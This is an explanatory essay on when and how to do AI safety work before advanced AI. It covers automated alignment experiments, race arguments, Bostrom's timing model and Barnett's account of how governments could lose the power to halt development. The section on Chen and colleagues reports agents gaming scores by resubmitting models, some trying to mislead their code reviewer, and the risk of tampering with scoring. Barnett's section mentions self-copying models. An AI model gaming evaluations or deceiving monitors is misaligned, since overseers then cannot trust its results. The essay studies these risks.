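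*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI on a limited version of this job. It covered ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, had an AI monitor approve the code, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could see the scores before trying again.

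The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. If a model answered honestly 40 percent of the time before training and 70 percent afterwards, it would have closed half the gap:

(0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5

Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores, which drops sharply if one score is low. For example, closing 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three tests gives a geometric mean of 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. The program also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

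The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, where none both scored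 above zero and left the model's other abilities intact.

Surprisingly, human ideas didn't help as starting points. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs with one of the researchers' ideas, and these runs did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This supports letting AI do much of the search for fixes to failures that people already know how to measure.

But the agents depended heavily on earlier human work. People had defined the failures and built the tests. For the tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, 98 percent of the agents' methods built on an approach published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey for that failure, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though they ran each version only once. If everyone had put this research off in 2023 because they expected AI to do it better in 2026,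 the AI would have had much less to work with. This is a good example of what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by early work that makes AI's help available sooner.

Some of the agents also cheated. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of these became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

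In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This setup is closer to what the companies need, since they want each model to help make its successor safe. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising for that audit, so the score probably overstates how well it did.

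### When there is no score to improve

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions whose answers no program could grade. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles what a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors graded the results as if they were reviewing for the conference.

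They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and needing the team to fix only one software bug. Their judgement was much weaker. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that type could work, a conclusion one of the authors called "a huge leap".

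AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. It covers only two papers, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the submissions. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The researchers repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures.

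Both research teams used Claude Opus 4.8 for their main experiments, so the choice of model can't explain why one set of agents succeeded and the other failed. The difference in tasks seems the most likely explanation. Chen's agents could try a method, get a numerical result about half an hour later, and try again, while Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing. That fits the forum author's worry that AI will get good first at work that can be checked. Newer models may do better, though. Zvi, in *AI #195* (2026), mentions Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out after the two studies.

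In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry more about research that is wrong but convincing than about bad papers that graders reject, which do little damage. Their argument doesn't assume that any AI is deliberately sabotaging the work.

Some research tasks, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check, while others depend on judgements that people tend to get wrong, such as whether a set of test results shows that a new model is safe. If developers train agents to produce work that humans approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that humans don't notice. Agents with the same training may also share blind spots. Suppose that three safety tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if they all have the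 same flaw, all three will miss it one time in ten, and a developer who assumes independence will underestimate that risk by a factor of 100.

Human researchers make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because they might discover the mistake only after a company has released a dangerous system. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break hard judgements into pieces small enough to check, but Bowkis and colleagues consider both remedies unsolved research problems. It is also unknown how often such errors would occur, because the argument describes what could go wrong and is not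 based on measurements.

### Political problems

Neither experiment gave AI a political problem to solve. Chen and colleagues could score the agents because they had defined failure in advance, and Kirgis and colleagues could ask people who had spent months on the same question. Political disputes often lack both an agreed standard and an accepted judge. If a port wants to automate its cranes, the dockworkers and the owner may disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and neither side will let the other judge the result.

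AI could still help here. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest AI negotiators that could see both sides' confidential information, work out a deal and then forget everything except the deal. At the port, such a negotiator might discover that the owner would pay more for retraining than the union had dared to ask for. It couldn't make the owner negotiate, though, and an owner who expects to need half as many dockworkers next year has a good reason to delay.

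## Rivals, urgency and the cost of safety measures

Some people agree that safety work before the transition would help but think its drawbacks are too great. They worry that a rival will win while a careful developer is still running tests, or that people who are ill today will die before a cure arrives. There is also a philosophical argument that safety measures could make the eventual disaster bigger.

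### The race and the safety tax

In 2025, the US senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China in AI was "to outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many such statements from American officials and AI companies. The reasoning is that safety rules slow the careful country down and let a careless one get ahead, and that the winner decides how safe everyone is. On this view, the careful country should hurry now and use its lead to impose rules later.

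Whether it is right to postpone safety work depends partly on the safety tax, the extra time, extra money or lost performance that comes with building a system safely. A developer six months ahead of its rival would still finish four months ahead if safety work took two extra months, but would finish three months behind if it took nine.

The tax may grow as AI becomes more capable, because a more dangerous system needs more protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario covering the 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. (Li Gan is not the Gans who modelled AI adoption.) Without extra protection, the first system stays well below a ceiling of about 5 percent risk of catastrophe a month. The last system's unprotected risk, measured as a monthly rate, would be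 about 57 times the ceiling. Getting it below the ceiling takes at least 17 months of safety research, even for a lab that does nothing else.

Other changes could make the tax smaller. AI can do some of the safety research, as Chen and colleagues' agents did for failures that people already knew how to measure. Growing computing power also helps. In Gan's scenario, it quadruples every year, so after a year spent on safety, a lab needs an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to develop its models at the original speed.

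Someone can take the AI race seriously and still want to use part of a lead for safety work. Dario Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries. By 2026, Gan reports, he was arguing that slower progress could give safety work a year or two.

### Does giving up regulation buy security?

Abiri accepts, for the sake of argument, that countries are racing, and asks whether deregulation makes the winner more secure. He thinks the claim that it does rests on three false assumptions.

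One assumption is that a lead will last. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that is only months ahead has little time to impose rules on anyone, so winning first and fixing problems later looks like a poor plan. But a short lead makes a long pause by one country riskier. Even a few months could matter a great deal if AI had started to speed up AI research, in which case past gaps between products would be a poor guide.

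The race argument also assumes that deregulation speeds up development. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies, and cites a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The review is decent evidence that regulation doesn't always cripple an industry, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a safety test that delays a new AI model by six months. His claim is also about well-designed rules, which a legislature may fail to write.

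Abiri disputes the remaining assumption, that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He argues that it would bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then wider access to bioweapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control. He is most convincing about dangers to the country that built the system. For example, if a company doesn't protect its model from theft, its country can lose both its lead and its safety. But domestic rules can't stop a foreign rival from building something dangerous, so his argument supports testing and security requirements better than it supports a long halt in one country.

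The rival may also be less careless than the argument suggests. When China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a proposed licensing requirement but kept security assessments and made companies register their algorithms. Abiri sees the dropped requirement as a sign of the same competitive pressure. Still, an American company that had to pass a security assessment would have been competing with Chinese companies that had to pass one too.

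### People who die while others wait

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so some people it could have saved would die during a delay. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that after a successful launch they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

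(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth of its value each year. After a year it is 18 percent, a gain of 2 percentage points. But the average person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing the launch. Since they would have had an 80 percent chance of surviving a launch now, waiting also loses them about 2 points. The gain is only just larger than the loss, and it shrinks as the risk falls, so the best wait is short. In the paper's tables it is 8.1 months.

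The general formula for the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch. Each death rate is 1 divided by the life expectancy. If the formula gives a negative number, the best wait is zero.

Bostrom uses the same 40 years for everybody in this calculation, but he stresses that the best date differs between people. Other life expectancies in the same formula, again with the risk falling by a tenth each year, give very different answers:

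| Years of life left without superintelligence | Best wait if the initial risk is 20 percent | Best wait if the initial risk is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 4 months |
| 20 | None | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 70 | 5.4 years | 14.1 years |

The best launch date differs between generations, and between people who are comfortable now and people who aren't. At a risk of 20 percent, a woman in her late seventies would do best with an immediate launch, while her great-grandson would do best with a delay of more than five years. People who are sick or poor also have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Bostrom concludes that a policy that prioritizes the worse off should probably choose an earlier date.

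The results also depend on how much people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best wait drops to zero. With a 50 percent risk and no safety progress, the best choice is to launch immediately if people don't discount the future, and never to launch if they do.

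Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for safety work for some months, or perhaps a few years, before full deployment. This requires whoever has the system to be willing and able to pause. He likes the idea of a leading developer using some of its lead to pause, but notes that leads are currently only a few months long. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For instance, governments might exempt military projects, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive afterwards.

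His argument is about the harm of launching later, but a lot of safety work doesn't delay the launch. If researchers work alongside the developers and reduce the risk at the earliest possible launch from 50 percent to 20 percent, the best wait in his formula falls from 9.4 years to 8 months. Anyone who worries about people dying in the meantime therefore has a strong reason to want that work done early.

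### What the life-year count leaves out

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive today, deliberately leaving out future generations and questions such as the moral status of digital minds. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He explains in a preface that he had also planned to cover the case for minimising extinction risk, but set it aside because the paper was getting too long. That omission matters because someone who cares about whether humanity has a future would accept a much longer wait to reduce the risk.

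Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks the disclaimer isn't enough. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since policymakers might act on it. He also doubts that many people share the preferences in the model, and suspects that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as the world not ending. The reply was that this wish is real but belongs in a different analysis, and that concern for one's children, which favours waiting, has a counterpart in concern for one's parents.

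Haggstrom also complains that the paper doesn't mention consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a surgeon asks the patient first. Bostrom also notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass his first test. A patient can reasonably accept a dangerous operation for herself without thinking she may impose that trade on 96 other people.

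### The climber who is sure to fall

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she will break a few bones if she falls now, but a fall from higher up could kill her.

They think some AI safety measures may work like the chalk. For example, AI that seems safe attracts more funding, and the money pays for more powerful AI. Their argument has four premises:

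- A safety failure will happen, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails than it would be without them.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

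The paper considers three kinds of reply. Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than danger grows. People who favour mitigation accept that a failure will come but want to limit the damage. Holists, as the paper calls them, look beyond the first failure. They argue that people may learn from it, that AI's benefits may outweigh the harm, or that even if a catastrophe is inevitable, it is still worth preventing smaller disasters before then.

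Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always relies on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can get. They add that near-perfect safety takes great precision, whereas causing damage takes none. Even if AI improved safety as fast as it increased danger, random fluctuations would sometimes put danger ahead, and the results would be worse the more powerful the AI had become.

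Suppose that without a safety measure AI is certain to fail early and do damage of 8, and that with it any failure comes later and does damage of 64. The measure is worth adopting only if its chance of preventing failure altogether is above 87.5 percent. If the later failure would do damage of only 16, any chance above 50 percent is enough. The argument against the measure is therefore much stronger for someone who expects the damage to grow very steeply.

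It also relies on the early failure changing what happens next. If the climber gets up after her first fall and starts climbing again, withholding the chalk has only injured her once more before a later, worse fall. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and then a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that the village should be saved, but say the answer is less clear if its destruction might lead the town to protect itself better. That is possible, but it fits poorly with their reply to people who hope to learn from failures, where they doubt that anyone could learn fast enough to keep up with AI.

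The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to sterilising surgical instruments, and they accept that handles fixed to the cliff might be a great idea, since the climber could grab one as she fell. A limit on how powerful AI may become also differs from chalk, because it keeps the climber low. They mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their view. The argument also doesn't support building powerful AI first and making it safe afterwards, since that means giving the climber chalk when she is already high up.

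### How much safety a month of research buys

The best pace for AI development depends heavily on how productive safety research is. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 50 percent, it is best not to wait at all if research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, because progress is too slow to justify the delay. The best wait rises to 9.4 years at 10 percent a year, then falls to 3.9 years at 50 percent and 1.7 years at 90 percent, because the work is done sooner.

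Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing this number. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below the ceiling without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months, since a rival would need about a year to catch up. In the scenario, each month of a lab's usual safety research, which takes 5 percent of its computing power, removes 8.3 percent of all later risk. If the lab used everything it had for safety, it could halve the risk every 2.9 months. The final system's risk must be halved almost six times, which would take about 17 months at that rate, and the lab has 30 months in total.

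If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months of nothing but safety research isn't enough, and no policy can keep both promises. At 69 percent or more, one policy that works is to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow the original development path a year late, with all spare computing power going to safety. Between those figures, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

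At 69 percent, this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for the scenario at full speed. But customers get no service until development is finished, and they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of initial safety work is enough, and customers lose about 4 percent.

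In Bostrom's model, unproductive research can be a reason to launch at once, because he accepts a high risk when the reward is large enough. The regulator in Gan's model has ruled out a high risk, so if research is unproductive, she has to give up either the risk ceiling or the deadline.

The models also differ on when to pause. In Gan's main comparison, a 12-month pause for safety research at the very start cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting until month 9 is clearly better only if research becomes three times as productive as AI improves and half of what researchers learned early on stops being useful. Even then, the risk is 27 percent with the later pause and 30 percent with the early one. After about month 16, pausing makes catastrophe more likely, because the existing system is already dangerous to run. Gan assumes that the danger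 ends when the final system is complete, which makes late pauses look worse than they otherwise might. Bostrom is more hopeful about late pauses because he thinks researchers could study the finished system under controlled conditions before its release. The choice between an early and a late pause therefore depends a lot on whether researchers can safely contain such a system while studying it.

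Gan's numbers are judgments, not measurements, and come from the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. The 75 percent risk is far above the medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Assuming a lower risk leaves the 57 and 69 percent thresholds unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Doing some of that research early is one way to find out, and a regulator who could rule out the worst case could safely allow a shorter delay. If labs put the research off until their systems are already dangerous, the regulator will have to decide how fast they may proceed without that evidence.

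## How governments can lose the power to act later

A regulator who waits for better evidence assumes that she will still be able to act on it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could prevent governments from imposing the most drastic kind of rule, a limit on developing more advanced AI, if they came to see further development as too dangerous. In the earlier worked example, such obstacles would lower *q*, the chance that lawmakers can still impose the rule later.

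Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. He thinks governments could almost permanently lose the ability to act, perhaps without clear warning.

### The rules Barnett wants to keep possible

Barnett assumes the restrictions in a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would ban any training run that used more than a fixed amount of computing power. To enforce the ban, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody was using them for banned training. They would track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. Each country would also let others verify that it was complying.

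People could go on using existing AI systems, which Barnett doesn't consider catastrophically dangerous. His definition of that term covers any system that could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another that could, or be modified to do either. A model only good at speeding up AI research could therefore qualify, even if it had never harmed anyone.

A government that only wanted to slow AI development, or to require certain safety techniques in training, would still need much of the same monitoring. Barnett says this monitoring would matter less for rules that rely on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety work, which greatly limits his conclusion. After smugglers had spread thousands of chips around the world, a legislature could still make companies report incidents, but it might no longer be able to enforce a ban on training.

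### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes fifteen pathways in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers learn to evade chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | None |
| Limits on training | None | Developers train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less computing power for training |
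| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can run and copy itself without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI or to support its development; geopolitics changes | None |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he doesn't attach probabilities to them. He rates all three pathways that involve dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, but none of the political ones. The pathways also interact, and by his account eight of them could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model.

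Governments are fairly well placed to control AI hardware today, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips. But chips are spreading through legal sales and smuggling. Barnett cites a March 2026 CNN report that prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia AI chips to China. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips beforehand or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

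The number of untracked chips can matter more than their share of the total. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. The other 500,000 would still be enough for a very large secret training run if somebody could bring them together.

### Cheaper training

As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

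A ban becomes harder to enforce as dangerous models take fewer chips to train. Suppose that training one takes 100,000 chips today and that inspectors ignore clusters of 100 chips or fewer. Someone with a hidden cluster of 100 has a thousandth of the chips they need. If the requirement falls to a third of its level each year, their cluster will be big enough after about six years. If it falls by a factor of 60 each year, their cluster will be big enough after only 20 months.

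Governments could lower the limit on computing power for training and inspect smaller clusters, but they would have to search more buildings each time they lowered it. Barnett expects such limits to become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

Governments could also restrict the research itself, and Barnett thinks they would have to in order to hold AI back for more than a few months. They might track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is feasible while few people can advance the field. Such monitoring would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research.

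The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues (2024) looked at the main stage of training between 2012 and 2023 and estimated a factor of about 3. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training, and compares the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing power. Its estimate is a factor of 16 to 60. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates, all close to 3 or 4, so 60 is far above the usual figure.

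Evidence also suggests that small clusters benefit less from algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues' results imply that training became 22,000 times more efficient in eleven years. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested key innovations from that period on small training runs and could explain less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold, for a total gain of less than 100 times. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises this work, most of the gains came from innovations that help more as training runs get bigger. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at about 1.6 times a year when the amount of data and model size stay the same.

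These estimates give very different answers for the hidden cluster of 100 chips:

| Source of the estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time until 100 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 14.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 6.3 years |
| MIRI, low estimate | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60 times | 1.7 years |

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate and that chips don't improve. The lowest estimate may also be too reassuring, because a cluster of 100 modern chips may be much more powerful than the small training runs that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Still, a government with fifteen years has far less reason to hurry than one with less than two.

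### Copies that nobody can prove are gone

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few can run it afterwards. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers use thousands of chips at once to finish within months. If a training run takes 20,000 chips 100 days, it would take eight chips nearly 700 years.

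Running the finished model is much less work than training it, because the weights no longer change and the chips only have to produce one answer at a time. The chips mainly need enough memory to hold the weights. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models, which anyone can download, take up about a terabyte. Eight chips with 150 gigabytes of memory each could hold them with some room to spare.

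A ban on training can therefore concentrate on large data centres, but a ban on using a dangerous model would have to reach every small cluster that could run it. Even before a model is released, its weights are hard to account for, because developers keep many copies on different chips during training and save more along the way. If the United States trained such a model and then deleted every copy, China could not confirm the deletion. An employee might have kept a copy, or a spy might have taken one before the inspectors arrived. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and says that the developer would have to remain under surveillance even after claiming to have deleted everything.

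If the developer shares the weights with a small group, the police may be able to stop the weights from spreading, although they couldn't be sure nobody had made another copy. Barnett thinks that once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from running the model. A model that could copy itself to new servers would be even harder to stop. He cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as using electromagnetic pulses against electronics on the ground, and says even these might fail because some data centres have shielding.

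He therefore advises preventing the training of such models. This depends on recognising a dangerous model before it exists, and Barnett says nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it. Unlike the argument about cheaper training, this one doesn't depend on a disputed rate of progress.

### Path dependence

Changing course can also become harder without any single event as dramatic as the release of a dangerous model. Political scientists call a process path-dependent when early steps in one direction make it harder to switch to another. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates this with an urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing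 red again rises from a half to two-thirds, and after a second red ball it rises to three-quarters. Nobody can predict the final proportions, but the early draws affect them far more than the late ones, because adding one ball hardly changes the mix once the urn holds a thousand.

Pierson borrows four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefits of using what others use, and expectations about what others will choose. Suppose a hospital installs AI software to manage its appointments. The hospital spends money to connect its patient records, and its clerks learn the new system. Nearby clinics buy the same software so that they can exchange bookings, and other suppliers design their products around it because they expect it to last. A later law could still ban the software, but that would be far more disruptive than refusing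 to approve it at the start.

Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence. Competition can drive a badly run company out of business, but it rarely does the same to a public institution. Constitutions often make change difficult on purpose, and people in power can write rules that increase their power. Politicians also face the downsides of a change now, while the benefits may come after they have left office. In 1981, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, reportedly refused to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term deficit because it was "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010".

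The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that markets avoid many such traps because investors can profit by backing whatever will be better in the long run. Pierson partly accepts this for products but not for institutions, since nobody can patent a well-designed regulator or raise venture capital to build one.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) applies Pierson's idea of path dependence to AI. Herrera's warning about leaving regulation until last is much like Collingridge's, though he doesn't test his argument with data. Path dependence also supports Dickinson and Frazier's warning about bad early statutes.

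### Dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies

Barnett expects AI development to become harder to restrain as AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving. People may support further development because AI has helped with medical research or they have grown attached to an AI companion. A ban on new training would leave existing systems running, which should reduce opposition, but investors who had counted on better systems would still lose money.

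People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. In the theoretical model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), human ability can drop suddenly once AI passes a certain level, and it recovers far more slowly than it declines. In the model, a society that delegated a skill for ten years would need centuries of practice without AI to regain it. This seems hard to believe for most skills, since people can learn from books, recordings or countries that delegated less. The paper presents the sudden drop and the slow recovery as predictions for others to test. As a remedy, it proposes doing some tasks without AI. In one version of the model, doing a fifth of all tasks this way preserves 92 percent more human ability. A hospital could try something like this by having its radiologists read scans unaided one day a week.

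AI companies have an interest in encouraging dependence. Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own systems to persuade the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. He also cites a February 2026 report by the consumer group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists in the United States worked on AI, though that figure doesn't show how many of them opposed regulation. In Barnett's account, dependence and company influence reinforce each other. For instance, a company whose software runs a city's payroll has a stronger argument against sudden restrictions, and may use its influence to win more such contracts.

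### What Barnett would do now

Barnett doesn't ask governments to halt AI development yet. He recommends five kinds of preparation:

- Find out where AI chips are, crack down on smuggling, and require new chips to report their location in order to work. Limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power through the cloud.
- Keep chip production in few places by controlling exports of manufacturing equipment.
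- Pay for research into ways of telling whether chips are training a model or only running one, because current methods are mostly prototypes.
- Require developers to report their systems' abilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who raise concerns. Governments could add outside audits or permanent inspectors.
- Start talks between the United States and China, for example by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

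Barnett says that these measures would have "relatively small costs today" but doesn't estimate them. The costs probably are small compared with those of halting AI development, but they would be larger for some than for others. A university that wanted its own chips might have to rent them from a cloud company, and a chipmaker would lose customers. Moving more computing to the largest cloud companies could also strengthen some of the firms whose influence worries him. The reporting requirements look like the least burdensome of these measures, and they would also help a government that never wanted to halt AI development.

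*Radical Optionality* similarly argues for building the capacity to govern AI now, because doing so takes a long time. It also acknowledges that acting too early has downsides.

### How much of this holds up

Barnett works for MIRI, whose *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance concludes that the only acceptable course is for humanity to build an "off switch" for AI development and then probably use it. That position may explain why he judges the future mainly by whether a halt would still be possible, though it doesn't make him wrong about smuggled chips or copied weights. Most of his pathways would matter less to someone who would never want a halt.

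Some of the pathways are speculative, as Barnett says of new ways to make chips and AI that needs far less computing power. He also admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and concludes that governments should act before they have clear evidence. That is reasonable for precautions that impose little burden, but it is too broad as a general rule because a government could use the same reasoning to justify almost any restriction at almost any time.

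In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is a more sympathetic critic who supports "building the brakes". He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. He calculates that if the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, a secret project with 1 percent of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in about four and a half years. A pause might slow this progress by leaving fewer chips for experiments, or AI researchers might speed it up. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. Those first years would be the most valuable for safety research, so even a control that eventually fails could be worth having.

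He also worries about what effective controls would require. Inspectors can look for data centres, but to be confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that he finds frightening. An international body strong enough to enforce a ban could abuse its power, and democracies might give up a lead to authoritarian rivals.

Carlsmith is less convinced that rivals will inevitably refuse to cooperate. In his example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has a reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush, but it may well prefer to go slowly if its rival does too. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for such cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear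 sites under these treaties, despite deep distrust and decades after each had built its first bomb. Warheads are much harder to copy than model weights, though, so the precedent is more encouraging for inspecting data centres than for controlling a model that has leaked.

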